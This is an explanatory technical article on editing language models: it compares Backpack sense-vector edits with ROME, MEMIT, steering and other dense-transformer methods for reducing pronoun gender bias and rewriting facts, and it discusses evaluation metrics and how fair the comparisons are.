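# Editing language models built to be edited, compared with editing dense transformers

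## Two routes to an editable language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Model editing means changing one behaviour of a trained model, such as stating a wrong fact or repeating a stereotype, without changing the rest. Researchers do this in two ways. Some train an editable architecture, a model with an explicit internal part that people can later use to change its behaviour. Others start with a dense transformer, the ordinary kind of language model. Its internal vectors mix many features and it has no parts meant for editing, so they look inside the trained model for a place to intervene.

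The prompt "The nurse said" is a convenient test case because many models continue it with "she" far more readily than with "he". They learn this habit from their training text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) note in *Speech and Language Processing* that a model repeatedly exposed to sentences like "The professor said that he" might link professors with male pronouns only. An edit for the nurse prompt should make the two pronouns equally likely. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained models on this exact prompt in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, and several of the measures below come from their work.

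### From tokens to probabilities

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a learned vector for each one. An earlier draft chapter of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) describes the rest as a stream, in which a vector at each token's position passes up through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds something to it. These vectors are called the model's hidden vectors, or hidden states. Near the bottom of the stack, the vector mostly represents the current token, and near the top it usually represents the next token.

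Each layer has two main components, attention and an MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feedforward layer). Attention computes weights over the current and earlier positions and adds a weighted sum of information from them. It is the only component that carries information between positions, so without it "nurse" could not influence the word after "said". The MLP works within a single position. It multiplies the vector by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons; the original transformer had 2,048 of them for a hidden vector of 512 numbers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the MLP as refining and enriching what attention has gathered. Most stored facts also seem to be in the MLP weights, according to *An introduction to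 graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024), which is why methods for editing facts target those weights.

At the top, one last matrix turns the final hidden vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. These scores are the logits. A function called softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. The total cancels when one probability is divided by another, so

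p(she) / p(he) = exp(logit of "she" − logit of "he").

If a model gives "she" a probability of 0.30 and "he" a probability of 0.05, "she" is six times as likely and its logit is higher by ln 6, about 1.79. Any edit that makes the two pronouns equally likely has to close that gap, whichever part of the model it changes.

### Why a dense transformer is hard to edit cleanly

Dense transformers are hard to edit partly because a neuron rarely stands for one idea, such as "nurses are women", and does nothing else. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that some sharing is unavoidable when a layer reacts to many more features than it has neurons, because each neuron must then react to more than one feature on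 average.

The usual explanation is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) developed in very small networks. A network can represent more features than its vectors have dimensions if it gives the features directions that are almost, but not exactly, at right angles. These directions interfere a little, but most features are absent from most texts, so two overlapping features rarely appear together. The paper treats the basic phenomenon as likely to generalize to large models and the particular geometry as much more doubtful.

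This overlap gives edits side effects. Suppose the direction for "female" and the direction for some unrelated feature have a cosine of 0.2. Pushing a hidden vector 10 units along the "female" direction then also moves it 2 units along the other. Later layers process the shifted vector non-linearly, and the outcome depends on the rest of the text. Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Backpack Language Models* that almost any intervention on a transformer has complex effects that vary with context. Good edits are still possible, but an editor has to measure their side effects because the edit alone isn't enough to predict them.

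### Building the handle in, or finding it afterwards

The three most relevant editable architectures are Backpacks, codebook models and concept bottlenecks. A Backpack learns several fixed sense vectors for each vocabulary item and predicts from a weighted sum of them, so an editor can scale down one sense of "nurse" wherever the word appears. A codebook model replaces a layer's output with the sum of a few vectors, or codes, from a learned list, and an editor can switch individual codes on. A concept bottleneck makes its prediction through neurons trained to represent named concepts, and an editor can raise or lower their activations.

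ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) rewrites the weights of one MLP layer in a dense transformer to give a subject a new association. MEMIT (Mass Editing Memory in a Transformer) spreads many such changes over several layers. Both are locate-and-edit methods, which find the weights that store an association and rewrite them directly. Activation steering instead adds a vector to the hidden state while the model runs.

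The main argument for building an editable part into a model is that an editor can then change something the model uses. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make this argument at length in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, and they have a stake in it, since their company, Guide Labs, develops an 8-billion-parameter model with a concept bottleneck. One of their examples is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on hidden vectors. A probe may recover "female" from the hidden vector at "nurse" even though the model doesn't use that information to pick a pronoun, in which case an edit there would achieve nothing. A Backpack avoids this problem. As Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026) explain in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, its output scores are linear in the sense vectors, so each sense's contribution to a prediction can be calculated exactly.

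A Backpack's design guarantees how a sense vector enters the prediction, but that doesn't always make the vector useful to edit, because training may not collect the nurse stereotype in one sense, separate from the rest of the word's meaning. Hewitt and colleagues say in their own paper that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, and that they believe no architecture is. Editing dense transformers also has the practical advantage of working on models that already exist.

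Both routes allow lasting and temporary edits. In a dense transformer, ROME and MEMIT change the weights, so the edit is present every time anyone runs that copy of the model. Steering adds a vector without changing the weights, and the old behaviour returns once the vector is removed. Prompting is also temporary, since it changes the context and activations but not the weights. In an editable architecture, an editor can rewrite a sense vector and save the result, or scale the vector down during a single run. Comparing a saved ROME edit with a concept neuron turned up for one reply therefore mixes a difference in architecture with a difference in how long the edit lasts, and it is easy to attribute the effects of the second to the first.

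### What counts as a good edit

This example compares two hypothetical edits to the same dense transformer. The blunt edit multiplies the odds of "he" against "she" by six in every context. The narrow edit makes the two pronouns equally likely after the exact words "The nurse said" and changes nothing in other contexts. Neither edit changes the probabilities of other words. All the numbers are invented, and each pair gives "she" first and "he" second.

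| Prompt | What it tests | Before | Blunt edit | Narrow edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said | efficacy | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.175 / 0.175 | 0.175 / 0.175 |
| I went over to talk to the nurse; | generalization | 0.24 / 0.04 | 0.14 / 0.14 | 0.24 / 0.04 |
| The nurse put down her pen and said that | locality (hard negative) | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.34 / 0.14 | 0.45 / 0.03 |
| The teacher said | locality | 0.20 / 0.10 | 0.075 / 0.225 | 0.20 / 0.10 |

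Efficacy is whether the edit works on the prompt it was made for. Some papers, including *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025), call it reliability. For pronouns, Hewitt and colleagues count an edit as a success when the probabilities of "he" and "she" are within a factor of 1.5 of each other. Both edits pass easily. An edit that pushed "he" and "she" down to 0.001 each would also pass, because the criterion only compares the two probabilities.

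Generalization is whether the edit also works on rephrased or more natural prompts. Hewitt and colleagues used the second prompt in the table to test this, and the narrow edit fails completely on it, with the odds still at six to one. The training prompt could not have ruled out this failure, because both edits fit it perfectly. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) argues that many different edited models fit the requested change, and that which one results depends on poorly understood tendencies of the editing algorithm.

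Locality is whether behaviour that the edit should not touch stays the same. The blunt edit does badly on this, turning a mild lean towards "she" after "The teacher said" into a stronger lean towards "he". The pen sentence is a hard negative, a test prompt that resembles the edited case but where the edit should not apply. Here, "her" has already settled the nurse's pronoun, yet the edit raises "he" from about 6% to 29% of the two pronouns' combined probability.

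Real editors fail in both of these ways. *ALOE* (2026) reports tests on Qwen3-8B with streams of up to 1,301 edits. ROME's edits carried over to rephrasings, but its locality score was 0.20 or less, where 1 means that answers to unrelated prompts did not change. GRACE keeps its edits in a lookup table beside the model, and they took effect on almost no rephrasings.

A locality score also depends on how fine-grained the metric is. *KLOD* (2026) counts how often the edited model's predicted token matches the original model's. If "she" was the most likely token in the pen sentence before the edit, it still is, so the sentence counts as unharmed. KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, does detect the shift. It is the sum over all tokens of p × log(p / q). With p as the edited model and q as the original, it is about 0.12 for the pen sentence after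 the blunt edit and zero after the narrow one. Swapping p and q gives 0.08, so a reported value means little without the direction. A high value is not always bad. The blunt edit also scores 0.12 on "The nurse said", where the change is intended.

Perplexity, the broadest check, is the exponential of a model's average loss per token. The loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Calvin University's *Logits and Perplexity in Causal Language Models* describes perplexity as a measure of the model's surprise at a text, so lower is better. An average loss of 3 gives a perplexity of about 20, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing at random among 20 tokens.

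Averages hide local damage, though. One of the limits that Hewitt and colleagues set allows the loss on general text to rise by a factor of at most 1.0001, for example from 3 to 3.0003. In the pen sentence, the blunt edit raises the loss by about 0.27 when the true next word is "she". If the loss rose that much on one token in every thousand and stayed the same on the rest, the edited model would still be within the limit. Exam scores can hide damage too. In *Is Fine-Tuning an Effective Solution?* (2025), most edited versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct did about as well as the unedited model on locality questions drawn from MMLU, a general multiple-choice test, while questions written specifically to test locality showed clear differences between the editing methods.

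### Conditions for a fair comparison

To show that one architecture is easier to edit than another, an experiment needs the same task, comparable models, equal tuning effort and the same limit on damage from the edits, and few experiments meet all four conditions.

Comparing editing methods on the same task requires giving them the same information. MEMIT is designed for edits in which someone has marked the subject. On the gender task with Pythia 6.9B, a dense transformer, Hewitt and colleagues found that MEMIT raised the success rate by 7.3 percentage points when it received plain text and by 32.2 points when the subject was marked. Another method could look better or worse than MEMIT depending on which of these results it was compared with.

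With these models, an experimenter can match a Backpack to a transformer in size or in quality, but not both. The 170-million-parameter Backpack in the 2023 paper has the same perplexity as a 124-million-parameter transformer, and Hewitt and colleagues say that the two are not comparable in size. Skianis and colleagues instead matched size and training budget, at about 70 million parameters, and the Backpack had a worse perplexity, 24.60 against the transformer's 21.09.

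The two kinds of model may also behave differently before editing. On a pronoun test where 1 means no bias, the 2023 Backpack scored 4.34 before editing and the transformer scored 7.02. The Backpack paper offers no strong hypothesis for this gap. When starting scores differ, one model can show the larger percentage reduction in bias while the other ends with the better score.

Tuning effort matters because every method in the 2024 experiments was highly sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. Hewitt and colleagues tried 10 random settings for each combination of task, model and method on the Pythia transformers, and 25 for each task and method on the Backpack. Methods within each experiment therefore got the same number of tries, but comparing the Backpack's results with Pythia's means comparing the best of 25 tries with the best of 10.

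The limit on how much editing may increase a model's loss can by itself determine how well a method scores. When Hewitt and colleagues finetuned all of the Backpack's weights, the average success rate over six tasks rose by 5.7 points with a limit of 0.1% and by 0.3 points with a limit of 0.001%.

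## Reducing gender bias

The 2023 Backpack paper tests for the kind of bias in the nurse prompt. Turning down one sense vector removed up to 65% of the bias in a Backpack, while a similar edit to a dense transformer removed 5%. This comparison overstates the difference between the architectures because the dense edit was weak. Dense methods from 2025 and 2026 remove much more bias, though their side effects are harder to predict.

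### How a Backpack predicts the next word

Hewitt and colleagues gave each token 16 sense vectors in most of their Backpacks. One feed-forward network, shared by the whole vocabulary, computes all 16 from the token's embedding (its learned vector in the model's lookup table). Learning each sense vector separately would take 50,257 tokens × 16 senses × 768 numbers, or about 618 million parameters. With the shared network, the largest model uses 46 million parameters for its sense vectors.

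Training shapes each sense vector to help predict words in some contexts. Nobody labels the vectors, and they are not dictionary senses. For example, sense 3 of "pizza" raises the probability of "cutter", and sense 7 of "Apple" raises that of "macOS" and "Siri". The same sense number often plays a similar role for many different words, possibly because all the senses come from the same network.

The model takes in context through an ordinary transformer, which has 124 million parameters in the largest model. The transformer ends in one attention head per sense, and each head assigns a contextualization weight to every position so far. A softmax produces the weights, so they are never negative and sum to one across the positions for each sense. After "The nurse said", the weights for sense 10 might be 0.1 on "The", 0.7 on "nurse" and 0.2 on "said".

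The model then adds everything up. Write C(x_j)_ℓ for sense ℓ of the token at position j, and α_ℓij for the weight of that sense when the model predicts the word after position i. The output vector is

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

For a three-token prompt, o_i is a sum of 3 × 16 = 48 weighted sense vectors. The logit of a word w is the dot product e_w · o_i, where e_w is the embedding of w. The model uses non-linear computation only to produce the senses and their weights, so the logits are a linear function of the weighted senses.

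### Scaling one sense

The dot product of e_w with a sum equals the sum of the separate dot products, so each sense adds its own amount to every logit. Suppose an editor multiplies sense m of the token at position p by a number δ. Only one term of the sum changes, and the logit of w changes by exactly

(δ − 1) × α_mip × (e_w · C(x_p)_m)

The relevant quantity for a pronoun edit is the log-ratio log(p(she)/p(he)). Sense m of the word x_p contributes c = α_mip × (e_she − e_he) · C(x_p)_m to this log-ratio, so multiplying the sense vector by δ changes the log-ratio by (δ − 1)c.

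In an invented example, the log-ratio after "The nurse said" is 1.5, which makes "she" exp(1.5) ≈ 4.48 times as likely as "he", and one sense of "nurse" contributes 1.0 of it. Removing that sense (δ = 0) leaves a log-ratio of 0.5, which comes from other senses and other words, so "she" is still 1.65 times as likely. Reversing the sign of the sense (δ = −1) gives a log-ratio of −0.5, so "he" is now 1.65 times as likely as "she". Setting δ = −0.5 gives parity in this context but would miss it in most others, because the weight on the sense and the contributions of the other words vary.

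The edit does not change the contextualization weights, because the transformer that computes them takes the embeddings as input, not the sense vectors. It also has no effect on text that doesn't contain "nurse". Both guarantees depend on editing the finished sense vector directly. Changing the shared feed-forward network would alter the senses of other tokens too, and changing the embedding of "nurse" would also alter the weights.

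In texts that do contain "nurse", the edit affects more than the pronouns, because a sense vector has a dot product with every word in the vocabulary. In the trained model, sense 10 of "nurse" favoured "professional" slightly more than "She", so removing it also makes "professional" less likely. The formula applies to hard negatives too. In "The nurse put down her pen and said that", the senses of "her" are intact and presumably still favour "she", but the edit removes whatever sense 10 of "nurse" was adding to the score for "she". If the edited model then writes "he" where it would have written "she", the changed context can alter the weights for all later words.

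### The sense 10 experiment

Hewitt and colleagues inspected the trained senses and noticed that one sense, number 10, expressed gender stereotypes through pronouns for many stereotyped profession nouns, including "nurse", "CEO" and "teacher". They tested 40 profession nouns in 13 prompts, such as "My CEO said that". For each prompt, they divided the probability of the likelier pronoun by that of the less likely one, so that a lean in either direction counted as bias, and averaged the ratios. An unbiased model scores 1.

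| Model | Edit | Bias ratio | Bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | none | 7.02 | |
| Transformer | remove the gender direction from the noun's embedding | 6.72 | 5% |
| Transformer | remove a tuned fraction of it | 7.02 | 0% |
| Backpack | none | 4.34 | |
| Backpack | remove sense 10 of the noun | 2.88 | 44% |
| Backpack | remove a tuned fraction of it | 2.16 | 65% |

The tuning used five other prompts and set a separate fraction for each noun. The percentages measure how much each edit reduces the ratio's excess over 1, which is perfect balance. The unedited Backpack's ratio exceeds 1 by 3.34, and removing sense 10 lowers it by 1.46, a 44% reduction. As a share of the whole ratio, the same drop would be 34%.

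Even the best result, 2.16, is well above the factor of 1.5 that Hewitt, Chen and colleagues later allowed for a successful pronoun edit. A few extreme prompts can also raise an average of ratios sharply (nine prompts at 1 and one at 20 average 2.9), so the average doesn't show how many prompts came close to balance.

The Backpack was less biased before anyone edited it, which accounts for part of the difference between the final scores. The dense baseline is also a problem. Hewitt and colleagues took the difference between the embeddings of "he" and "she" as a gender direction and removed it from the embedding of each profession noun. Like the Backpack edit, this changes one vector per word, and it adapts a 2016 method for older, context-free word vectors. In a dense transformer, though, the embedding is only the input, and the twelve layers that follow can still recover the association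 between nurses and women from what is left in the vector. Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg found in 2019 that this type of projection reduces bias only superficially, leaving words with similar biases clustered together, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara recount in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025).

The experiment therefore shows that a one-vector edit works much better on a Backpack than on a transformer's embedding. It can't show that dense transformers are hard to debias, because it didn't test edits to their hidden states or layer weights.

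### Weights that can subtract

In the original Backpack, context can ignore a sense by giving it a weight near zero, but it can't make a sense count against a word. Skianis and colleagues removed this restriction in the differential Backpack. For each sense, their model computes two sets of softmax weights and subtracts the second from the first:

weights = softmax₁ − λ × softmax₂

Here λ is a number that the model learns for each sense. When "bank" appeared in a financial sentence, the weight on its river sense fell to −0.50, so that sense lowered the logits of words it normally makes more likely. In an original Backpack, the weight in the same situation was +0.06. The logits are still linear in the sense vectors, so the formula for scaling a sense still holds, but α can now be negative.

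Skianis and colleagues tested debiasing on 20 profession nouns in six templates. For each noun, they found the sense whose dot products with "he" and "she" differ most, and changed its weights while the model ran. They either halved the weights, set them to zero (removal) or made them all negative (suppression). The bias score is the average absolute value of log p(he) − log p(she), so 0 is perfect balance, and 1.92 means one pronoun is typically 6.8 times as likely as the other. An edit can reduce bias by wrecking the model's predictions, so they also measured the KL divergence between the edited and original predictions over the non-gendered vocabulary. The table gives the bias score, with the KL divergence in brackets.

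| Parameters | Backpack | Unedited | Removal | Suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | original | 1.14 | 0.98 (0.007) | 0.86 (0.030) |
| 70M | differential | 1.77 | 1.58 (0.024) | 1.47 (0.095) |
| 170M | original | 1.74 | 1.20 (0.052) | 1.19 (0.173) |
| 170M | differential | 1.92 | 1.38 (0.015) | 1.16 (0.056) |
| 350M | original | 1.29 | 0.96 (0.037) | 0.93 (0.233) |
| 350M | differential | 1.49 | 1.16 (0.011) | 1.01 (0.042) |

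At 170 million parameters, suppression cut the differential Backpack's bias by 39.7% at a KL divergence of 0.056, compared with 31.4% at 0.173 for the original Backpack. At 70 million parameters, it cut the original Backpack's bias by about 25% and the differential one's by about 17% at three times the KL. Skianis and colleagues have no explanation for this reversal, and they tested only one training run per model and size.

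The differential Backpack starts out more biased at every size, so the percentage reductions make its advantage look larger than the final scores do. At 170 million parameters, removal leaves the original Backpack with a bias score of 1.20 and a KL of 0.052, while suppression leaves the differential one with 1.16 and 0.056. At 350 million, the original is slightly better on both measures, with a bias score of 0.96 and a KL of 0.037, compared with 1.01 and 0.042. At these two sizes, signed weights let an editor remove more bias for a given amount of disturbance, but the edited model ends up about as biased as the edited original.

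In the original Backpack at 170 million parameters, suppression barely improved on removal (1.19 against 1.20). Skianis and colleagues consider this consistent with the idea that only a model trained with negative weights can use them. Overshooting could also explain the result. In the invented example above, removal leaves a log-ratio of 0.5 and reversal leaves −0.5, which are equal in a score based on absolute values. The jump in KL is less surprising, because suppression moves every logit in the original Backpack twice as far as removal does, and for small changes KL grows with roughly the square of the change. That predicts about a fourfold rise, and the actual rises were between 3.3-fold and 6.3-fold.

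Each of these edits changed perplexity on general text by less than 0.004. Most of that text presumably mentions none of the 20 professions, so the KL divergence is the more informative check. Skianis and colleagues did not run this test on a dense transformer, although they had trained several to compare perplexity.

### Gender senses in a search engine

In *Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture*, Afzali, Velae and colleagues (2025) applied sense scaling to ranking search results. They took the 170-million-parameter Backpack, replaced its word predictions with a single relevance score, and finetuned it on MS MARCO, a large collection of search queries and passages. To find the gendered senses, they compared the sense vectors of paired words such as "he" and "she". A sense is strongly gendered if its vectors for the two words point in nearly opposite directions.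 They then halved the two most gendered senses for every word in the text, a much broader edit than reducing one sense of one noun.

The bias score compares how often female and male words occur in the top-ranked passages for 1,765 queries that don't mention gender. For the top ten passages, halving the senses lowered the score from 0.064 to 0.053, while BM25, a standard keyword method, scored 0.062. Ranking quality fell slightly, from a mean reciprocal rank of 0.334 to 0.325. This measure is 1 when the first result is always relevant and 0.5 when the first relevant result is typically the second. A GPT-2 ranker of matched size with the same training still did worse, at 0.316.

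However, Afzali and colleagues include GPT-2 only in the comparison of ranking quality. They report no bias score for it and did not try to debias it, so we can't conclude from their study that a Backpack ranker is easier to debias than a dense one. The bias score counts only six words ("she", "woman", "her", "he", "man" and "him"), and because it averages signed differences, queries that lean towards women cancel out queries that lean towards men. A small non-linear network computes the relevance score from the weighted senses, so the exact formula for the effect of scaling a sense no longer applies to the final output.

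### Editing the weights of dense transformers

ROME and MEMIT do badly at reducing gender bias in a dense transformer when applied directly. *LFTF* (Qin, Ding and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Llama 3.2 3B, along with MEND, which trains a small network to produce weight changes, and a revised version of ROME. The average gap between the probabilities of "he" and "she" grew from 0.26 to between 0.90 and 0.98. For "The nurse smiled because", the original model gave "she" 53% and "he" 2%, while the edited model gave "she" 0% and "he" 100%. On a second set of prompts, which contain a hint such as "his" or "her" and so resemble hard negatives, the score for following the hint fell from 0.50 to zero. These methods make one chosen answer likely, so "equally likely" cannot be set as their target. The failure comes mostly from this objective, and a different objective does far better.

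*BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) also trains small networks to produce weight changes, but its loss pulls the probabilities of a stereotyped sentence and its opposite together. For example, the edited model should give "Girls tend to be more soft than boys" the same probability as the sentence with "determined" in place of "soft". A second loss term preserves the probability of a nonsense version that uses "fish" instead. On the gender part of StereoSet, a benchmark of such sentences, four unedited models gave the stereotyped version the higher probability in 66% to 72% of cases. After editing, they did so in 46% to 49% of cases, close to the ideal of 50%.

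The edits had substantial side effects. The share of cases in which the model ranked a meaningful sentence above the nonsense one fell by 4.8 percentage points for Gemma 2B and 13.4 points for Llama 3 8B. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, edited versions of Llama 3 scored 65.2% on average, down from 70.0%. Another method, which projects a bias direction out of the representations, lowered Llama 3's score on the nonsense test by only 0.2 points, but the model still preferred the stereotype 69% of the time.

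Two details weaken the evidence from the near-perfect 50% scores. A model that strongly prefers the stereotype in half the pairs and strongly rejects it in the other half also scores 50%. And when Xu and colleagues replaced the key words with synonyms to test generalization, the unedited models already scored between 45% and 53% on gender, so there was little bias left to remove. After editing, Llama 3 scored closer to 50% on this test, but Mistral 7B went from 48% to 58%.

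Chand and colleagues tested BiasEdit again on ten dense models, using a part of StereoSet in which the stereotype appears in a second sentence. BiasEdit lowered the preference for the targeted stereotype in 72.5% of runs, more often than any other method they tried, but its results varied the most. Prompting succeeded in 45% of runs, and two ways of projecting out a bias direction succeeded in 35% and 42.5%. These rates count any drop in the preference as a success, even a drop to far below 50%.

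Chand and colleagues also used a score that combines balance with the ability to reject nonsense. Across all four methods and gender, race, religion and profession, this score improved significantly on the targeted bias in only 20.6% of cases. It worsened significantly in 31.5% of checks on untargeted biases. Reducing gender bias can therefore make a model worse on religion or race. The gender set has only 242 examples and the religion set 78, so some of the variation between runs is probably noise. Chand and colleagues also edited the second-to-last block in every model, whereas Xu and colleagues chose the best block or blocks for each. This difference may have put BiasEdit at a disadvantage in the retest.

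Qin and colleagues got a better balance between reducing bias and following gender hints by finetuning only the block that changes the hidden vectors most, which in Qwen2.5-7B was the last. The gap between "he" and "she" fell from 0.28 to 0.10 on the shortest prompts, and the model followed gender hints better than before (0.67 against 0.53). Finetuning the whole model closed the gap almost completely, to 0.01, but the model then ignored the hints. The one-block edit lowered accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50% to 37%, although accuracy on MMLU fell by only one point. It also made Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 7B worse at following hints.

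The hint prompts raise a general difficulty. A model should stop assuming that a nurse is a woman, but it should still know that "her" refers to a woman. *Dual Debiasing* (2025) presents a weight edit designed to remove stereotypes while preserving factual gender. In each of the twelve layers it changed, the edit erased about 99% of the measured link to stereotypes, but also 54% to 69% of the measured link to factual gender. The model's perplexity and question answering hardly changed. Since the edit was designed to preserve factual gender and erased so much of it anyway, stereotypes and factual gender probably overlap heavily in a dense transformer, as we would expect from superposition.

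### Editing the activations of dense transformers

The most convincing result for dense transformers comes from a more realistic task, screening job applicants. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave models résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. The models showed almost no bias when the prompts were simple and told them not to discriminate. Adding ordinary details, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, produced differences in interview rates of up to 12%.

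Their remedy works on the hidden vectors of four open models with 12 to 27 billion parameters. For gender, they find a direction u that separates the average hidden vector of texts about men from that of texts about women, and then move every hidden vector v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the male texts average 2 along u and the female texts average 6, for example, the edit sets every vector's component along u to the midpoint, 4. It does the same for race, at every token and in every layer. The edit brought the differences in interview rates below 2.5% in all cases and usually below 1%. The drop in MMLU score ranged from 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B to 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B. Setting the component to zero instead of the midpoint left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

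The directions came from short synthetic scenarios and still worked on real résumés, which is good evidence that they generalize. The main figures are for race, and gender shows the same pattern with a smaller effect. Karvonen and Marks aimed to make decisions fair, and they say a model might still associate nurses with a gender afterwards, so we can't tell from their results how the edit would affect the nurse prompt. Moving every token to the midpoint might also weaken legitimate information, such as the "her" in the pen sentence, and MMLU would be a poor test for that.

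Steering can also change the pronoun without erasing the gender information in the hidden vector. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on Llama-2-7B that pushed hidden vectors from one gender towards the other. Adding a steering vector switched the preferred gender in 92.6% of cases, yet a newly trained probe could recover the original gender with 99.3% accuracy, up from 78.1% before the edit. The paper's own method switched the preferred gender in 99.2% of cases and lowered the probe's accuracy to 63.3%, but it also lowered a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's profession from 56.2% to 49.5%. The edit came just before the final matrix, so no later layer could have used the remaining gender information. If the edit were made in an earlier layer, later layers could use that information to restore the bias.

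The groups behind these dense results and the Backpack results each measured bias with a different test. The Backpacks also have at most 350 million parameters, while most of the dense models have billions. In 2024, Hewitt, Chen and colleagues edited both a Backpack and dense Pythia models on one gender task. Sense finetuning, which updates a Backpack's sense vectors, was possible only on the Backpack, so they edited the Pythia models with other methods, including MEMIT.

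### What a he/she ratio misses

Before the one-block edit by Qin and colleagues, Llama 3 8B gave "she" a probability of 0.502 and "he" 0.048 after a nurse prompt. After the edit, both were almost exactly 0.50, a nearly perfect result by the bias ratio. However, the ratio doesn't measure the pronouns' combined probability, which rose from 55% to 99.9% and left almost none for any other continuation, including "they". It also doesn't measure the milder, opposite effect of the sense 10 edit, which made "they" slightly more likely relative to "he" and "she".

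Skianis and colleagues acknowledge that their measure omits non-binary identities, languages other than English, and all bias outside pronoun prediction. The last omission can matter a great deal, because whenever bias appeared in the hiring study, it favoured female candidates over male ones. A model might therefore use "he" for a CEO and still be more likely to interview a woman, and an edit that balanced its pronouns could leave its hiring decisions unchanged.

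Most pronoun tests also measure bias tied to professions, though much of the bias comes from other words. *Guilt by Association* (2026) tested prompts that mention a gendered concept only in a person's surroundings, such as "Someone walked past a cosmetics store". Compared with neutral versions of the same sentences, these prompts multiplied Llama 3.1 8B's odds of favouring the stereotyped gender by about 2.1. When the person engaged with the concept directly, for instance by shopping at the store, the factor was about 2.5.

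Turning down sense 10 of "nurse" or "CEO" in a Backpack can't affect such a sentence, because it contains neither word. Limiting the edit to particular words prevents harm elsewhere but also leaves bias carried by other words. To reduce that bias, an editor would have to find and scale the gendered senses of "cosmetics" and every other word with similar associations. Afzali and colleagues avoided this by scaling two senses across the whole vocabulary, which somewhat reduced ranking quality. An edit to a direction in a dense transformer also applies regardless of which words appear. Karvonen and Marks's edit reduced racial bias even when the only clue to an applicant's race was the name of a college.

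## Changing facts in a dense transformer

ROME and MEMIT make one chosen answer likely, which is usually the right goal for a fact, though it was the wrong one for pronouns. For example, an editor might want a model to complete "The Space Needle is located in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle". *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME for single edits of this kind. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) introduced MEMIT, which extends the idea to thousands of edits at once.

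Both methods scored well on their original tests, but later experiments weakened the reasoning behind their choice of layers. ROME's layer was chosen by tracing where the model recalls facts. The experiments showed that the trace of a particular fact is almost useless for predicting which layer is best for editing it.

### Tracing a fact through the model

Any of a model's hidden vectors, at any token and layer, might carry the fact. Causal tracing measures how much each one matters by running the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the researcher saves every hidden vector. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle"), so the model has little information about which building the prompt mentions. The restoration run uses the same noisy input, except that the researcher overwrites one hidden vector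 with its saved value from the clean run. Later layers then compute as usual. The indirect effect of that vector is

p(Seattle, corrupted with one vector restored) − p(Seattle, corrupted)

A large effect means that this one vector carries enough information to bring back much of the answer, even though the input is still noisy.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL predicted correctly. The model has 1.5 billion parameters and 48 layers. The correct answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring vectors near the end of the prompt helped, as expected, because the model makes its prediction from the last token. Surprisingly, vectors in the middle layers at the last token of the subject also had a strong effect. Restoring only the layer 15 vector at that token recovered 8.7 percentage points, almost half of the loss.

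To separate the effects of the MLPs from those of attention, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time, because restoring a single output had almost no effect. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs 1.6. When they froze the MLP outputs at their corrupted values, restoring a hidden vector in the lowest layers no longer helped, so the early vectors seem to act through the MLPs above them. Based on these results, they proposed that the middle MLPs retrieve a subject's properties once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention later copies the information to the end of the prompt.

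Some facts don't fit the average pattern. The decisive word was "Windows" for "Windows Media Player" and "Mitsubishi" for "Mitsubishi Electric". But the average pattern extends beyond GPT-2. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Park and Jo (2026) found the same site in models that fill in masked tokens using the text on both sides, instead of predicting each token from the text before it.

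### Writing a fact into one matrix

ROME edits W, the second weight matrix of an MLP. It treats W as a lookup table from keys to values, where a key k is the activations of the layer's neurons, a value v is the layer's output, and Wk ≈ v for every stored pair. For example, at the last token of "Space Needle", the key identifies the subject, and the value holds what the layer adds about it, such as its city. The lookup is inexact because similar keys produce similar values. Meng and colleagues assume that pretraining has found the W that minimizes the total squared error over all the pairs.

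ROME starts an edit by computing a key k* for the subject. It runs the model on short random texts that end in the subject's name and averages the neurons' activations at the last token. The random texts make the key less dependent on any one context, and leaving them out lowered ROME's overall score on its main test from 89.2 to 86.1.

The method then uses gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model predict "Paris" if the MLP produced it at that token. This step doesn't change any weights. The loss rewards a high probability for "Paris" and penalizes any change in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a". Without this penalty, an edit to a building's location could also change the model's predictions about what kind of thing the building is.

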